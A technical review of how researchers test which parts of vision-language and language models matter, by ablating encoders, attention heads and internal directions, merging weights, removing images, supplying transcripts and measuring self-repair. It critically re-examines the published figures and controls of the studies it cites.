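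The table gives one score per design, without an error range. The results at different compute budgets aren't independent repeats, since they come from checkpoints of the same long training runs. Brown and colleagues provide better evidence by training separate models at five language-model sizes, from 0.6B to 6.4B. At every size, the model without an encoder needed about three times as much compute to match the one with an encoder. The encoder's lead is therefore well supported, but the 0.6-point advantage of the early image-only layers over the encoder could easily be chance.

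Tuning can even reverse the result of such a comparison. Shukor and colleagues had earlier found that models without an encoder did as well as models with one, or slightly better. Brown and colleagues suspect that the learning rate in that study was too low for the encoder. They also point out that Shukor and colleagues compared the models by their average loss over several kinds of data, which hid the effect on vision.

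The finding that pretraining adds little applies to encoders pretrained on the same pool of images as the whole model. SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, and an encoder like it might still contribute something that the model can't learn from the multimodal training data.

### Reading the encoder without the language model

Fu and colleagues compared encoders on their own with the same encoders, weights unchanged, inside a vision-language model. They used DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and an encoder trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and connected each to the 7B language model Vicuna.

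The six tasks need little outside knowledge. In the depth task, the model decides which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. In three matching tasks, it is given a marked point in one picture and picks the corresponding point from four in another. The match is the same part of an object in one task, a part with the same function in another, and the same spot in a changed view in the third. In the fifth task, the model picks the picture that shows a different object from the rest, and in the sixth, it decides which of two paintings shares the style of a third.

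Fu and colleagues read the encoders directly, mostly by comparing their output vectors. In the matching tasks, for example, they chose the point whose vector was most similar to that of the reference point. Only the depth task needed training, for a decoder that turns the encoder's output into a depth map. The table averages the published scores over the four encoders.

| Task | Chance | Encoder read directly | Vision-language model | Drop | Same model, blank image |
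|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 21.7 | 60.5 |
| Matching object parts | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 15.2 | 30.7 |
| Matching functions | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| Matching spots in a scene | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| Odd object out | 32.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 22.4 | 31.0 |
| Art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 22.5 | 43.8 |

The comparison favours the direct readout in one respect, because Fu and colleagues located the marked points themselves and chose the right calculation for each task, while the vision-language model had to understand the question, find the labels in the picture and answer with the correct letter. Some of the drop must come from these extra steps. The scores of about 16% on matching functions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, also suggest a strong bias towards certain letters or trouble with the answer format.

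Further tests suggest that the language model limits performance. Fu and colleagues applied the same readouts to the image tokens after the connecting network and each layer of the language model. The information mostly survived, although on some tasks it dropped sharply in the final layer. They also trained up to ten vectors on 1,000 examples and added them to the prompt, which helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Tuning the language model brought the largest gain on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the labelled points.

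Fine-tuning shows where a limited amount of training helps most, which may not be where the fault arose. Only the language model receives both the question and the image, so it is the natural place to learn which points to compare. According to Fu and colleagues, the language model also stayed frozen when the original models were trained, so it could not adapt to visual tokens. But they found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders for use in those models. All of these are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

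Other work supports the general conclusion. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed four models on judging the slant of a surface from its texture and placed the bottleneck at the interface with the language model. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. However, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that probe accuracy needs comparison with control tasks, and that differences between layers in what a probe can read don't measure how much information is lost. The first caution matters less for most of Fu and colleagues' readouts, which have no trained parameters and so can't have learned the task themselves.

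In tests by Takishita and colleagues, the language model largely made up for weakened CLIP features, so it isn't always the component that limits performance. It may compensate well when a task depends on recognising objects and their parts, but make poor use of the exact similarities between image regions that matching requires.

DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it never came first inside a vision-language model. Fu and colleagues take this as a warning against judging encoders by swapping them. The warning is reasonable, but the encoders' ranking inside the models is unreliable because most of those scores are close to chance. Swapping encoders can't show which is better if the rest of the model hardly uses either.

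### Merging in a reasoning model

Replacing the language model of a finished vision-language model would normally break its connection to the encoder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, avoided this by replacing it only in part. They took a vision-language model and a language model trained on mathematics, both derived from the same base model, and combined their weights:

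θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ · [θ(vision) − θ(base)] + (1 − λ) · [θ(maths) − θ(base)]

Here θ(vision) stands for the weights of the language model inside the vision-language model. Each bracket holds the changes that one kind of training made to the base model. Since λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, the base weights cancel:

θ(merged) = λ · θ(vision) + (1 − λ) · θ(maths)

The merged language model is therefore a weighted average of the two. Chen and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.9, which moves each weight a tenth of the way towards its value in the mathematical model. They left the encoder and the connecting network unchanged and did no further training. The next table shows how merging with Dart-Prop, a mathematical model, affected LLaVA-NeXT 8B.

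| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematical questions | 25.4 | 28.9 | +3.5 |
| MathVista, general questions | 51.7 | 48.7 | −3.0 |
| MathVerse, problem mostly in text | 25.9 | 30.7 | +4.8 |
| MathVerse, problem entirely in the image | 16.0 | 17.4 | +1.4 |
| MMStar, mathematical questions | 30.0 | 33.6 | +3.6 |
| MathVision | 13.8 | 14.8 | +1.0 |

Chen and colleagues chose λ by its results on MathVista, so the gain there may be slightly inflated, but scores on the other benchmarks also rose. Merging with MAmmoTH-2, a model trained for more general reasoning, raised the overall MathVista and MathVerse scores by at most half a point, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gains. The effect also varied by model. InternVL2-76B improved by about a point on most tests, while Idefics2-8B lost 1.3 points on MathVista's mathematical questions and 2.3 on MathVision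 when merged with Dart-Prop.

The mathematical model may have raised accuracy more by writing out the steps than through any new ability to reason. On geometry and algebra questions, the answers became several times longer, and accuracy rose roughly in line with the increase in length. Prompting the original LLaVA to write equally long solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

Chen and colleagues then tried to find out which layers of the language model handle perception and which handle reasoning. They replaced the weights of one attention or MLP block at a time and tested the model on MathVista. They assumed that MathVista's general questions mainly test perception and knowledge, and that its mathematical questions test perception and reasoning.

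| Model changed | Replacement weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaMA, its base model | General accuracy falls most for early layers, mathematical accuracy rises |
| Merged LLaVA | LLaVA before merging | Mathematical accuracy falls, mainly for later layers |
| LLaVA | The same constant for every weight | Largest losses in early and middle layers, up to 25 points on general and 10 on mathematical questions |
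| Merged LLaVA | The same constant for every weight | Larger mathematical losses than in LLaVA at nearly every layer |

They conclude that perception is located in the early layers and reasoning in the middle and late ones. The first two rows come from different models with different replacements, so they only resemble a double dissociation. The first row shows where LLaVA's visual training made changes that matter for general questions, and the second shows where the merger made changes that matter for mathematics. The second test leaves in place the weights that already let LLaVA solve some mathematical problems before the merger.

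Setting all weights to a constant disables a block more thoroughly, but it also disrupts the model. A matrix whose entries are all equal gives every output channel the same value, a pattern that never reached the later layers in training. Damage in an early layer also passes through all the layers after it, so early layers may appear important for almost any task. The losses on the two kinds of question also differ less as proportions than as points, since 25 points is about half of LLaVA's general score of 51.7 and 10 points is about two fifths of its mathematical score of 25.4. The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that reasoning has its own location, since after the merger nearly every layer matters more for mathematics.

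### Removing the whole image

Removing every visual expert amounts to removing the image, which leaves only the floor score v(∅). In Fu and colleagues' tests, a blank image lowered the average score by 6.8 points on art style, 4.0 on depth order and less than one on matching functions and finding the odd object. On the other two matching tasks, the average score was slightly higher with the blank image than with the real one. These scores were so close to the floor that swapping or masking the models' encoders could not reveal much about the encoders.

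Accuracy is a limited measure of how much a model relies on the image, because a model can use both image and text and still answer wrongly (*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, 2024). In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how far each part of the input moves the probabilities of the possible answers towards those the model gives from the text alone.

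Their players are the words of the question and blocks of the image. For a set S of these players, the value is

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

where p_text is the distribution over answers from the text alone, p_S the distribution when only the players in S are present, and p_∅ the distribution with none of them. A player with a positive Shapley value pulls the answer towards the text-only one, and a player with a negative value pulls it away. The score for language-prior bias, LPB, is approximately

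LPB ≈ average text value − max(0, −average image value)

An image thus lowers the score only if it pulls the answer away from the text-only one.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, whose pictures contradict common sense, for example by showing bananas that aren't yellow. Accuracy was 96% in the 10% of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the 10% with the highest. The rank correlation between LPB and correctness was −0.568 across all models and ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 within individual models.

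Much of this correlation follows from the design of the test. The Shapley values must add up to v for the complete input, and this v is larger the closer the model's final answer is to its text-only answer. On VLind-Bench-LP, the text-only answer is usually wrong and the only options are true and false, so a model that stays close to that answer will usually be wrong. The relation was much weaker on ordinary yes-or-no questions. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer from Qwen3-VL-8B, the wrong answer has the higher LPB about 63% of the time on one benchmark and 64% on another, compared with 50% by chance.

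A high LPB also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. If the image shows a yellow banana, image and text support the same answer, and the score doesn't reflect the image's contribution. For most of the models, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also shrank the images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, which may have weakened the visual evidence relative to normal use. They advise against ranking models by LPB because its scale depends on each model's text-only answers.

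LPB can still be useful in training. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues fine-tuned eight models to lower it, and accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP was on average 4.5 points higher than after the same fine-tuning without LPB. They repeated each run with three random seeds, and seven of the eight models improved. But the benchmark rewards answers that differ from the text-only one, so the gain may not extend to questions where common sense is right.

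Their comparison of removal methods is relevant to every test that uses a blank image. In 100 cases, they removed the image from Qwen3-VL-4B in several ways and compared the answers with those from a text-only run. The KL divergence was 0.37 when they blocked attention to the image tokens, 2.72 with a black image and 3.27 with a grey one. A blank image is still visual input, so a model may respond to it differently than to no image.

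Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, approached the question through information theory. They divided the information that a layer's image and question tokens hold about a target into four parts:

total = redundant + vision-unique + language-unique + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either the vision tokens or the language tokens, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over six types of question about photographs, about 82% of the information was language-unique and 6% was vision-unique. Wu and colleagues report that synergy was below 2%, but their averages are 1.28 bits of synergy out of 22.28 bits in total, which is about 6%.

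By the last layer, the question tokens have had many chances to take in visual information through attention. Any such information counts as language-unique if the image tokens no longer provide it, so the 82% is not the share of answers that the model could give without the image. Wu and colleagues likewise think that the model transfers visual evidence into the question tokens early on and reaches its decision in those tokens.

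The estimates also depend on strong simplifications. Wu and colleagues average all the image tokens into one vector, which blurs the difference between a cup on the left and a cup on the right, and could make the visual share too small. They then compress the vectors and transform them so that a formula for normally distributed variables applies. They define redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that image and question tokens provide separately:

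redundant = min(language total, vision total)

Subtracting this from both totals must leave at least one unique part at zero, but the published values for both parts are positive for five of the six question types. The formula as stated can't produce these values, though they may be sums of several separate estimates.

The totals are hard to interpret as well. An average of 22 bits could pick out one answer from several million, far more than these questions could require. An appendix defines the target as the model's score for the correct answer, a continuous quantity without this limit. Under that definition, the shares would describe what predicts the model's confidence in correct answers, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that the models had answered correctly. They acknowledge that the absolute values need caution.

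Wu and colleagues tested their account in LLaVA-1.6-7B by blocking attention from image to question tokens in all 32 layers. If the language-unique information had come from the image along this path, it should have fallen sharply. For questions about spatial relations it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits, and across the six question types the change ranged from −3.3% to +9.5%. They attribute the increases to compensation by later layers, but those layers would need another route for visual information to reach the question tokens, and they don't identify one. The estimate may instead reflect properties of the question itself, such as how confidently the model answers questions of that kind.

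## Reading text in images: removing attention heads and supplying text from outside

Prismer had a separate text detector that an experimenter could switch off. Many current vision-language models have no such part and read signs and documents with the same encoder and language model they use for everything else. To find out which parts do the reading, researchers remove much smaller components of the language model, such as attention heads or single directions in its internal vectors. They have to find these components first, and usually name them after the task they used to find them.

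### How to remove a head or a direction

A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. When the model is about to write a word, a head adds the following to the current token's vector:

head output = Σⱼ aⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, which may be a visual token, and aⱼ is the head's attention weight on that token. The attention weights determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what it passes on. Ablating the head means replacing its output with zeros or an average.

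A direction is a unit vector u in the same space as the tokens' vectors. To remove it from a vector h, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Like zeroing an encoder, this also deletes any constant part, which would be present even if the image contained no text.

### A direction for text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for such directions in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They painted over the text in copies of photographs, ran the originals and the copies through each model, and subtracted one set of vectors from the other at every layer. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, removed the top few at one layer or several, and tested the models on questions about text.

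In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, removal did the most damage at layers 16 to 20, about halfway through. The 8B version was most sensitive at layer 17. Phi-4 was most sensitive much earlier, at layers 3 to 9, as was InternVL3.5, at layers 2 to 3. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to how image information enters the language model, since Qwen3-VL feeds it into several early layers while the other two supply it all at the start.

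The location of this bottleneck varies between datasets. Removing the same directions harmed Qwen3-VL-4B's performance most at layer 18 on the original dataset, at layer 30 on a second benchmark and at layer 4 on a third. The peak at layer 18 also does not mean that text first becomes available there, because earlier layers may spread the same information over more directions than the experimenters removed.

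At layer 17, the first principal component accounts for 72.9% of the variance in the differences. This figure covers only what changes when text is removed from an image, not everything the model encodes about the text. One direction is unlikely to distinguish thousands of words, so it may mainly mark that text is present. It does seem specific to text. When Steinberg and Gal painted over areas without text, the first component accounted for only 12.3% of the variance, and removing the resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by just 0.1 points.

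They also measured side effects on counting objects, spatial reasoning and general questions about real scenes.

| Model | Directions removed | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Five, layers 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Five, layers 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Five, layer 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
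| Phi-4 | Three, layer 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | One, layer 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

In the 4B model, counting improved by 4.3 points and spatial reasoning fell by 2 points. Steinberg and Gal conclude that this model has modular circuits for reading and suggest that reading competes with other visual tasks for room in the model's vectors.

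These two ideas don't fit together well. If reading had its own module, removing it should leave counting unchanged, and if reading and counting compete for space, they aren't fully separate. The model also learns nothing after the removal, so it can't use any freed capacity. At most, later layers receive a cleaner signal. A simpler possibility is that numbers printed in some of the pictures distracted the model from counting the objects. Removal might also have shifted which numbers the model tends to give. Examining the answers that changed would help decide between these explanations.

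The gain is also uncertain. The paper lists the counting results for Qwen3-VL-4B twice, and the lists differ. Removing three directions at layers 17 to 20 raises the score by 2.1 points in one list and lowers it by 3.5 in the other. The 4.3-point gain is the same in both, but it is smaller than this discrepancy and comes from one of 14 combinations of layers and directions. Extending the same removal by one layer, to layer 20, lowers the score by 18.5 points instead. On general questions, removal at layer 18 alone lowers the score by 13 points, but removal at layers 17, 18 and 19 together raises it by one.

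Counting improved in four of the five models, so the effect may be real. But the control with painted-over areas covers only reading, so we don't know whether removing other directions at these layers would improve counting too. A test on attention heads included a random comparison for both tasks. Ablating the 93 heads that attended most selectively to text lowered reading by 8.2 points and raised counting by 5.0. Ablating 93 random heads lowered reading by 2.1 points and counting by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. But the chosen heads were mostly in layers 17 to 24, while the random ones could come from any layer, so depth may explain some of the difference.

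### Finding the heads that follow the text

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, controlled for depth. They studied three models trained specifically to transcribe documents, each with between 256 and 336 attention heads. At each step of transcribing a page, a head scored a hit if the model transcribed a piece of text correctly and the head attended most strongly to the part of the image showing that text. They divided each head's hits by the length of the correct text, averaged the result over pages, and took the 20 heads with the highest scores.

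They selected the heads separately on two groups of 160 examples, and the two selections shared at least 19 of the top 20 heads. They then measured the effect of removing the heads on 80 other examples. For comparison, they removed five random sets of heads that matched the chosen set's number of heads in each layer and included none of the top 20. In the table, the text score is an error rate, so lower is better. For tables and formulas, a score of 1 is perfect.

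| Content | Model | Intact | Top 20 removed | Random 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (error) | GLM-OCR | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.086 |
| Text (error) | MinerU2.5 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Text (error) | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| Tables | GLM-OCR | 0.964 | 0.061 | 0.932 |
| Tables | MinerU2.5 | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| Tables | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.978 | 0.111 | 0.950 |
| Formulas | GLM-OCR | 0.978 | 0.132 | 0.962 |
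| Formulas | MinerU2.5 | 0.982 | 0.528 | 0.983 |
| Formulas | PaddleOCR-VL | 0.948 | 0.286 | 0.925 |

Removing the chosen heads does far more damage than removing random ones in nearly every case. The exception is plain text in MinerU2.5, which the model still transcribes well without them. Other heads may already perform the same function there, or later layers may compensate for the removal.

An attention head can attend to the right place without being necessary. One attention head in MinerU2.5 gave half of its visual attention to the word "Forbidden" in a table cell, but removing it alone left the output unchanged. When the experimenters removed the top 20 heads together, the model wrote "Allowed" instead.

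### What random sets add

Removing random sets of heads gives an estimate of the general damage that any removal can do. This comparison matters most for Qwen3-VL-2B, a general model that Huangfu and colleagues also tested. Removing its top 20 table-reading heads lowered its score on tables by 0.280, but removing two groups of matched random sets lowered it by 0.227 and 0.283 on average, so the first drop alone is not good evidence that the chosen heads read tables. After the model received extra training in transcription, the drop was 0.436 for the chosen heads and less than 0.07 for the random ones.

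Studies of whole modules usually lack this comparison, because a model with five encoders has no pool of similar parts to sample from. Masking the EVA-02 encoder in Eagle-X4 destroys text reading, but nobody knows how much damage an arbitrary removal of the same size would do. An experimenter could approximate the control by zeroing the same number of channels, chosen at random from all the encoders.

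Random sets aren't a perfect control either. They match the chosen heads in number and layer but not in activity, and removing a head that hardly responds to the page can't do much harm. Heads that attend just as strongly to the wrong parts of the image would make a stricter comparison.

### Do these heads only read?

A large loss in reading when a head is masked doesn't show that the head is specialised for reading. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for specialisation with two kinds of task in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, which introduced the name "OCR heads" (for optical character recognition). They masked either the top 20 OCR heads or the top 20 retrieval heads, which copy passages from typed text. The scores below are for Qwen2-VL-7B.

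| Task | Intact | OCR heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about document images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Questions about typed passages | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |

This is close to a double dissociation, and it supports the claim by Baek and colleagues that the two groups are distinct. They also report little overlap between the groups, but the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) is 0.347. If the groups are the same size, each shares about half of its heads with the other.

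Huangfu and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from the same family, and reached the opposite conclusion, that reading mostly reuses a general mechanism for finding and copying. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 reading heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Removing the retrieval heads raised the transcription error from 0.111 to 0.623, while removing the reading heads reduced recall of facts from typed text from 0.906 to between 0.250 and 0.400, depending on whether the heads came from text, tables or formulas.

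In Qwen3-VL-2B, the result depended on how many heads were removed. Removing 20 reading heads left recall from typed text unchanged, but removing 27 lowered it from 1.000 to 0.406 for the table heads and 0.339 for the formula heads. For the text heads, it fell only to 0.967. An experimenter who stopped at 20 would have concluded that there were two separate mechanisms. Model size and the method of selecting heads may also explain part of the disagreement with Baek and colleagues.

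To test whether the shared heads matter for vision in general, Huangfu and colleagues removed them from Qwen2-VL-2B and asked the model whether particular objects were present in photographs, a task that needs the image but no copying. Accuracy fell by 0.22 to 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 points for matched random sets of heads, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

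This control is useful, but two features weaken it. It removed only 6 to 15 heads at a time, while the large losses in reading came from removing 20, and the result for Qwen3-VL-2B shows that removing a few more heads can make a great difference. It also used only yes-or-no questions. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, removed text-reading heads from Qwen3-VL-2B and found no effect on yes-or-no questions or questions with numerical answers. On questions such as what type of food a picture shows, accuracy fell slightly more than when random heads were removed, a loss that a test of object presence could miss. Huangfu and colleagues caution that their control doesn't establish that the heads are involved only in copying.

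Feucht and colleagues selected attention heads by how strongly their output favoured the word shown in the image. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% with their averages destroyed the ability to transcribe words in all four models tested, while doing the same to random heads from late layers did less damage. But when they forced the selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". The heads seem to put visual content into words, whether or not that content is writing.

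Locating an object may depend more on heads other than OCR heads. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for heads that attend to the object a phrase describes while the model writes the coordinates of a box around it. Masking 20 of these heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, much more than masking OCR heads did. The models still wrote valid boxes but put them in the wrong places, so the loss wasn't just due to malformed answers. Masking the same heads affected counting and spatial questions, so they too are used for more than the task used to find them.

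Huangfu and colleagues used a more precise intervention to find out what the reading heads pass on. They made pairs of images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". In Qwen2-VL-2B, they kept the heads' attention as it was for the first image but replaced the content the heads took from the digit with content from the second. For the "Score" pair, the model's score for "8" relative to "3" rose from −11.9 to −6.8. Across 184 text pairs, the average shift towards the new character was 4.48, compared with 0.66 for random heads and almost zero when the replacement came from elsewhere in the image. The heads therefore carry the identity of the character, which one could not infer from a fall in accuracy alone. But the model still answered "3" in the "Score" example, so enough information about the original digit must have reached the output by other routes.

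### Supplying the text from outside

Another approach leaves the model intact and gives it a transcript made by separate software. If the transcript replaces the image, the experiment tests whether external text can substitute for the model's own reading. It can't show how the model reads, because the transcript enters the language model without passing through the visual route. One model might recognise whole words in its encoder and another might copy characters through attention heads, yet both could get the same score when given the transcript.

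In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) ran this kind of test on 190 physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam. They used transcripts from EasyOCR, which garbles mathematical notation, and better ones from the model Gemma 3 27B. In another condition, they kept the question as an image but removed the diagrams.

| Model | Full image | Image without diagrams | Better transcript | Poor transcript |
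|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 66.3 | 57.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8 | 38.4 | 40.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 14.7 |
| InternVL3 78B | 23.6 | 21.6 | 28.4 | 13.7 |

Replacing the image with text lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 48.4 points with one transcript and 22.1 with the other. Neither figure measures the value of the model's own reading, because the transcripts also leave out the diagrams. It is fairer to compare the transcripts with the image without diagrams. Against that baseline, the better transcript lowers Gemini's score by 8.9 points and GPT-5's by 1.6. (Mukherjee and Ghosh attribute the 8.9 points to restored diagrams, although they define this condition as having none.) The standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.6 points on 190 questions, so the better transcript may be nearly as good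 as the models' own reading, but the poorer one clearly is not.

Gemma 3 scores 7.4 points higher from the better transcript than from the image without diagrams. If that gain isn't chance, it can't come from a better reader, because Gemma 3 wrote the transcript itself. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a much larger gain of this kind. They turned school mathematics problems into images, and Qwen3-VL-8B solved 30.7% of them. When the model transcribed each image and then received its own transcript as typed text, it solved 94.8%, about the same as with the original text.

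The model could evidently already read the problems. Sun and colleagues trace most of the gap to shorter answers, because most of the models they tested skip step-by-step working when given the problem as an image. If an outside text detector had supplied the same transcript, an experimenter could have credited the detector with 64 points for help with reading, even though the model didn't need that help. The effect also varies by model. On the same problems, GPT-5.2 scored higher from the image (96.5) than from its own transcript (68.2).

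A transcript can also be supplied alongside the image, to test whether it adds anything to what the model already reads. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, did this with 1,117 multiple-choice exam questions in six languages. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 55.4% with Qwen3.6-27B and from 57.7% to 51.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B, although the models were instructed to trust the image if the two conflicted. Two models also scored slightly lower with the transcript on open-ended questions.

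Basem and Christlein think duplicated fragments, broken formulas and text in the wrong order drew the models towards wrong answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test a corrected transcript. If accuracy stayed low with corrected text, the cause would more likely be the longer prompt or the way the models combine two versions of the same question.

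## Language models that compensate for a removed part

MinerU2.5 still transcribed plain text well without its top 20 reading heads. If later layers compensated for the missing heads, the small drop in performance understates what those heads do in the intact model. Researchers have measured such compensation in text-only language models, mostly by tracking scores inside the model rather than accuracy.

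A language model gives every possible next word a score, its logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, from which the model calculates the logits at the end. A part's direct effect on a word is the amount its own output adds to that word's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the part and lets all the later parts respond. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

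self-repair = change in the logit − change in the part's direct effect

Suppose that head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the right word, but removing A lowers the logit by only 0.6. The self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so later parts of the model compensated for 70% of A's contribution. If a single later head, B, is responsible, it could have compensated in two ways.

| Invented case | A, intact | B, intact | Sum | B after removing A | Fall in the logit |
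|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes over from A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| B stops opposing A | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first case, B takes over A's function after A is removed. In the second, B was already cancelling most of A's contribution, and without A it has nothing to cancel. An experimenter who records only the fall in the logit can't tell these cases apart. Accuracy may not change at all, because the model gives the same answer as long as the correct word still has the highest logit.

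### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace the first observation of self-repair to a study of indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave the bread to", the model should continue with "Tom". The study mapped the circuit for this task, meaning the set of internal parts that carries it out, which includes "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When the study's researchers ablated these heads, "backup name mover" heads began copying the name instead, and heads that normally lower the name's logit lowered it less. The researchers suspected that this was caused by dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

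In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, repeating this with 15 other prompts for each test, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

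After an attention layer that supported the answer was removed, another attention layer a little further on often increased its own support. Late MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, also lowered the logit of the model's preferred word less than before. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A straight-line fit between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for it worked best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from the MLP layers, which resembles the second case in the table more than the first.

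Direct effect doesn't measure true importance either. The early layers had almost no direct effect, yet ablating them did great damage because later layers depend on their output. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small total effect is not good evidence that a part is unimportant.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

Ablating a whole layer on one kind of prompt is a drastic and narrow test. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models from several families, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcorrected, so the correct word's logit rose after a head that had supported it was removed.

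Some of the repair came from a step that has little to do with the task. Before calculating the logits, the model divides its final vector by a scale S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter. The new scale S′ is then smaller than S, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

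Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later part has responded to the removal.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair, a different quantity, in another. They also counted negative shares as zero, which raises the average, and they advise treating the figure as a rough indication. This mechanism hardly affects benchmark accuracy, because the final rescaling multiplies all the logits by practically the same factor and so can't do much to change which word scores highest.

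Individual neurons in the last MLP layer did some of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron with the largest repair effect compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Before the ablation, such neurons had often been lowering the correct word's logit. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for the chosen head on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

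### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the later parts were already opposing the ablated part in the intact model and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested this by varying the strength of a signal in steps, because a single deletion can't distinguish a part that switches on only when another is removed from one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

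They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the city where a building stands. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for much of its answer. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement cut the model's margin between "true" and "false" by 53% to 57%.

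Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the statement being judged. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

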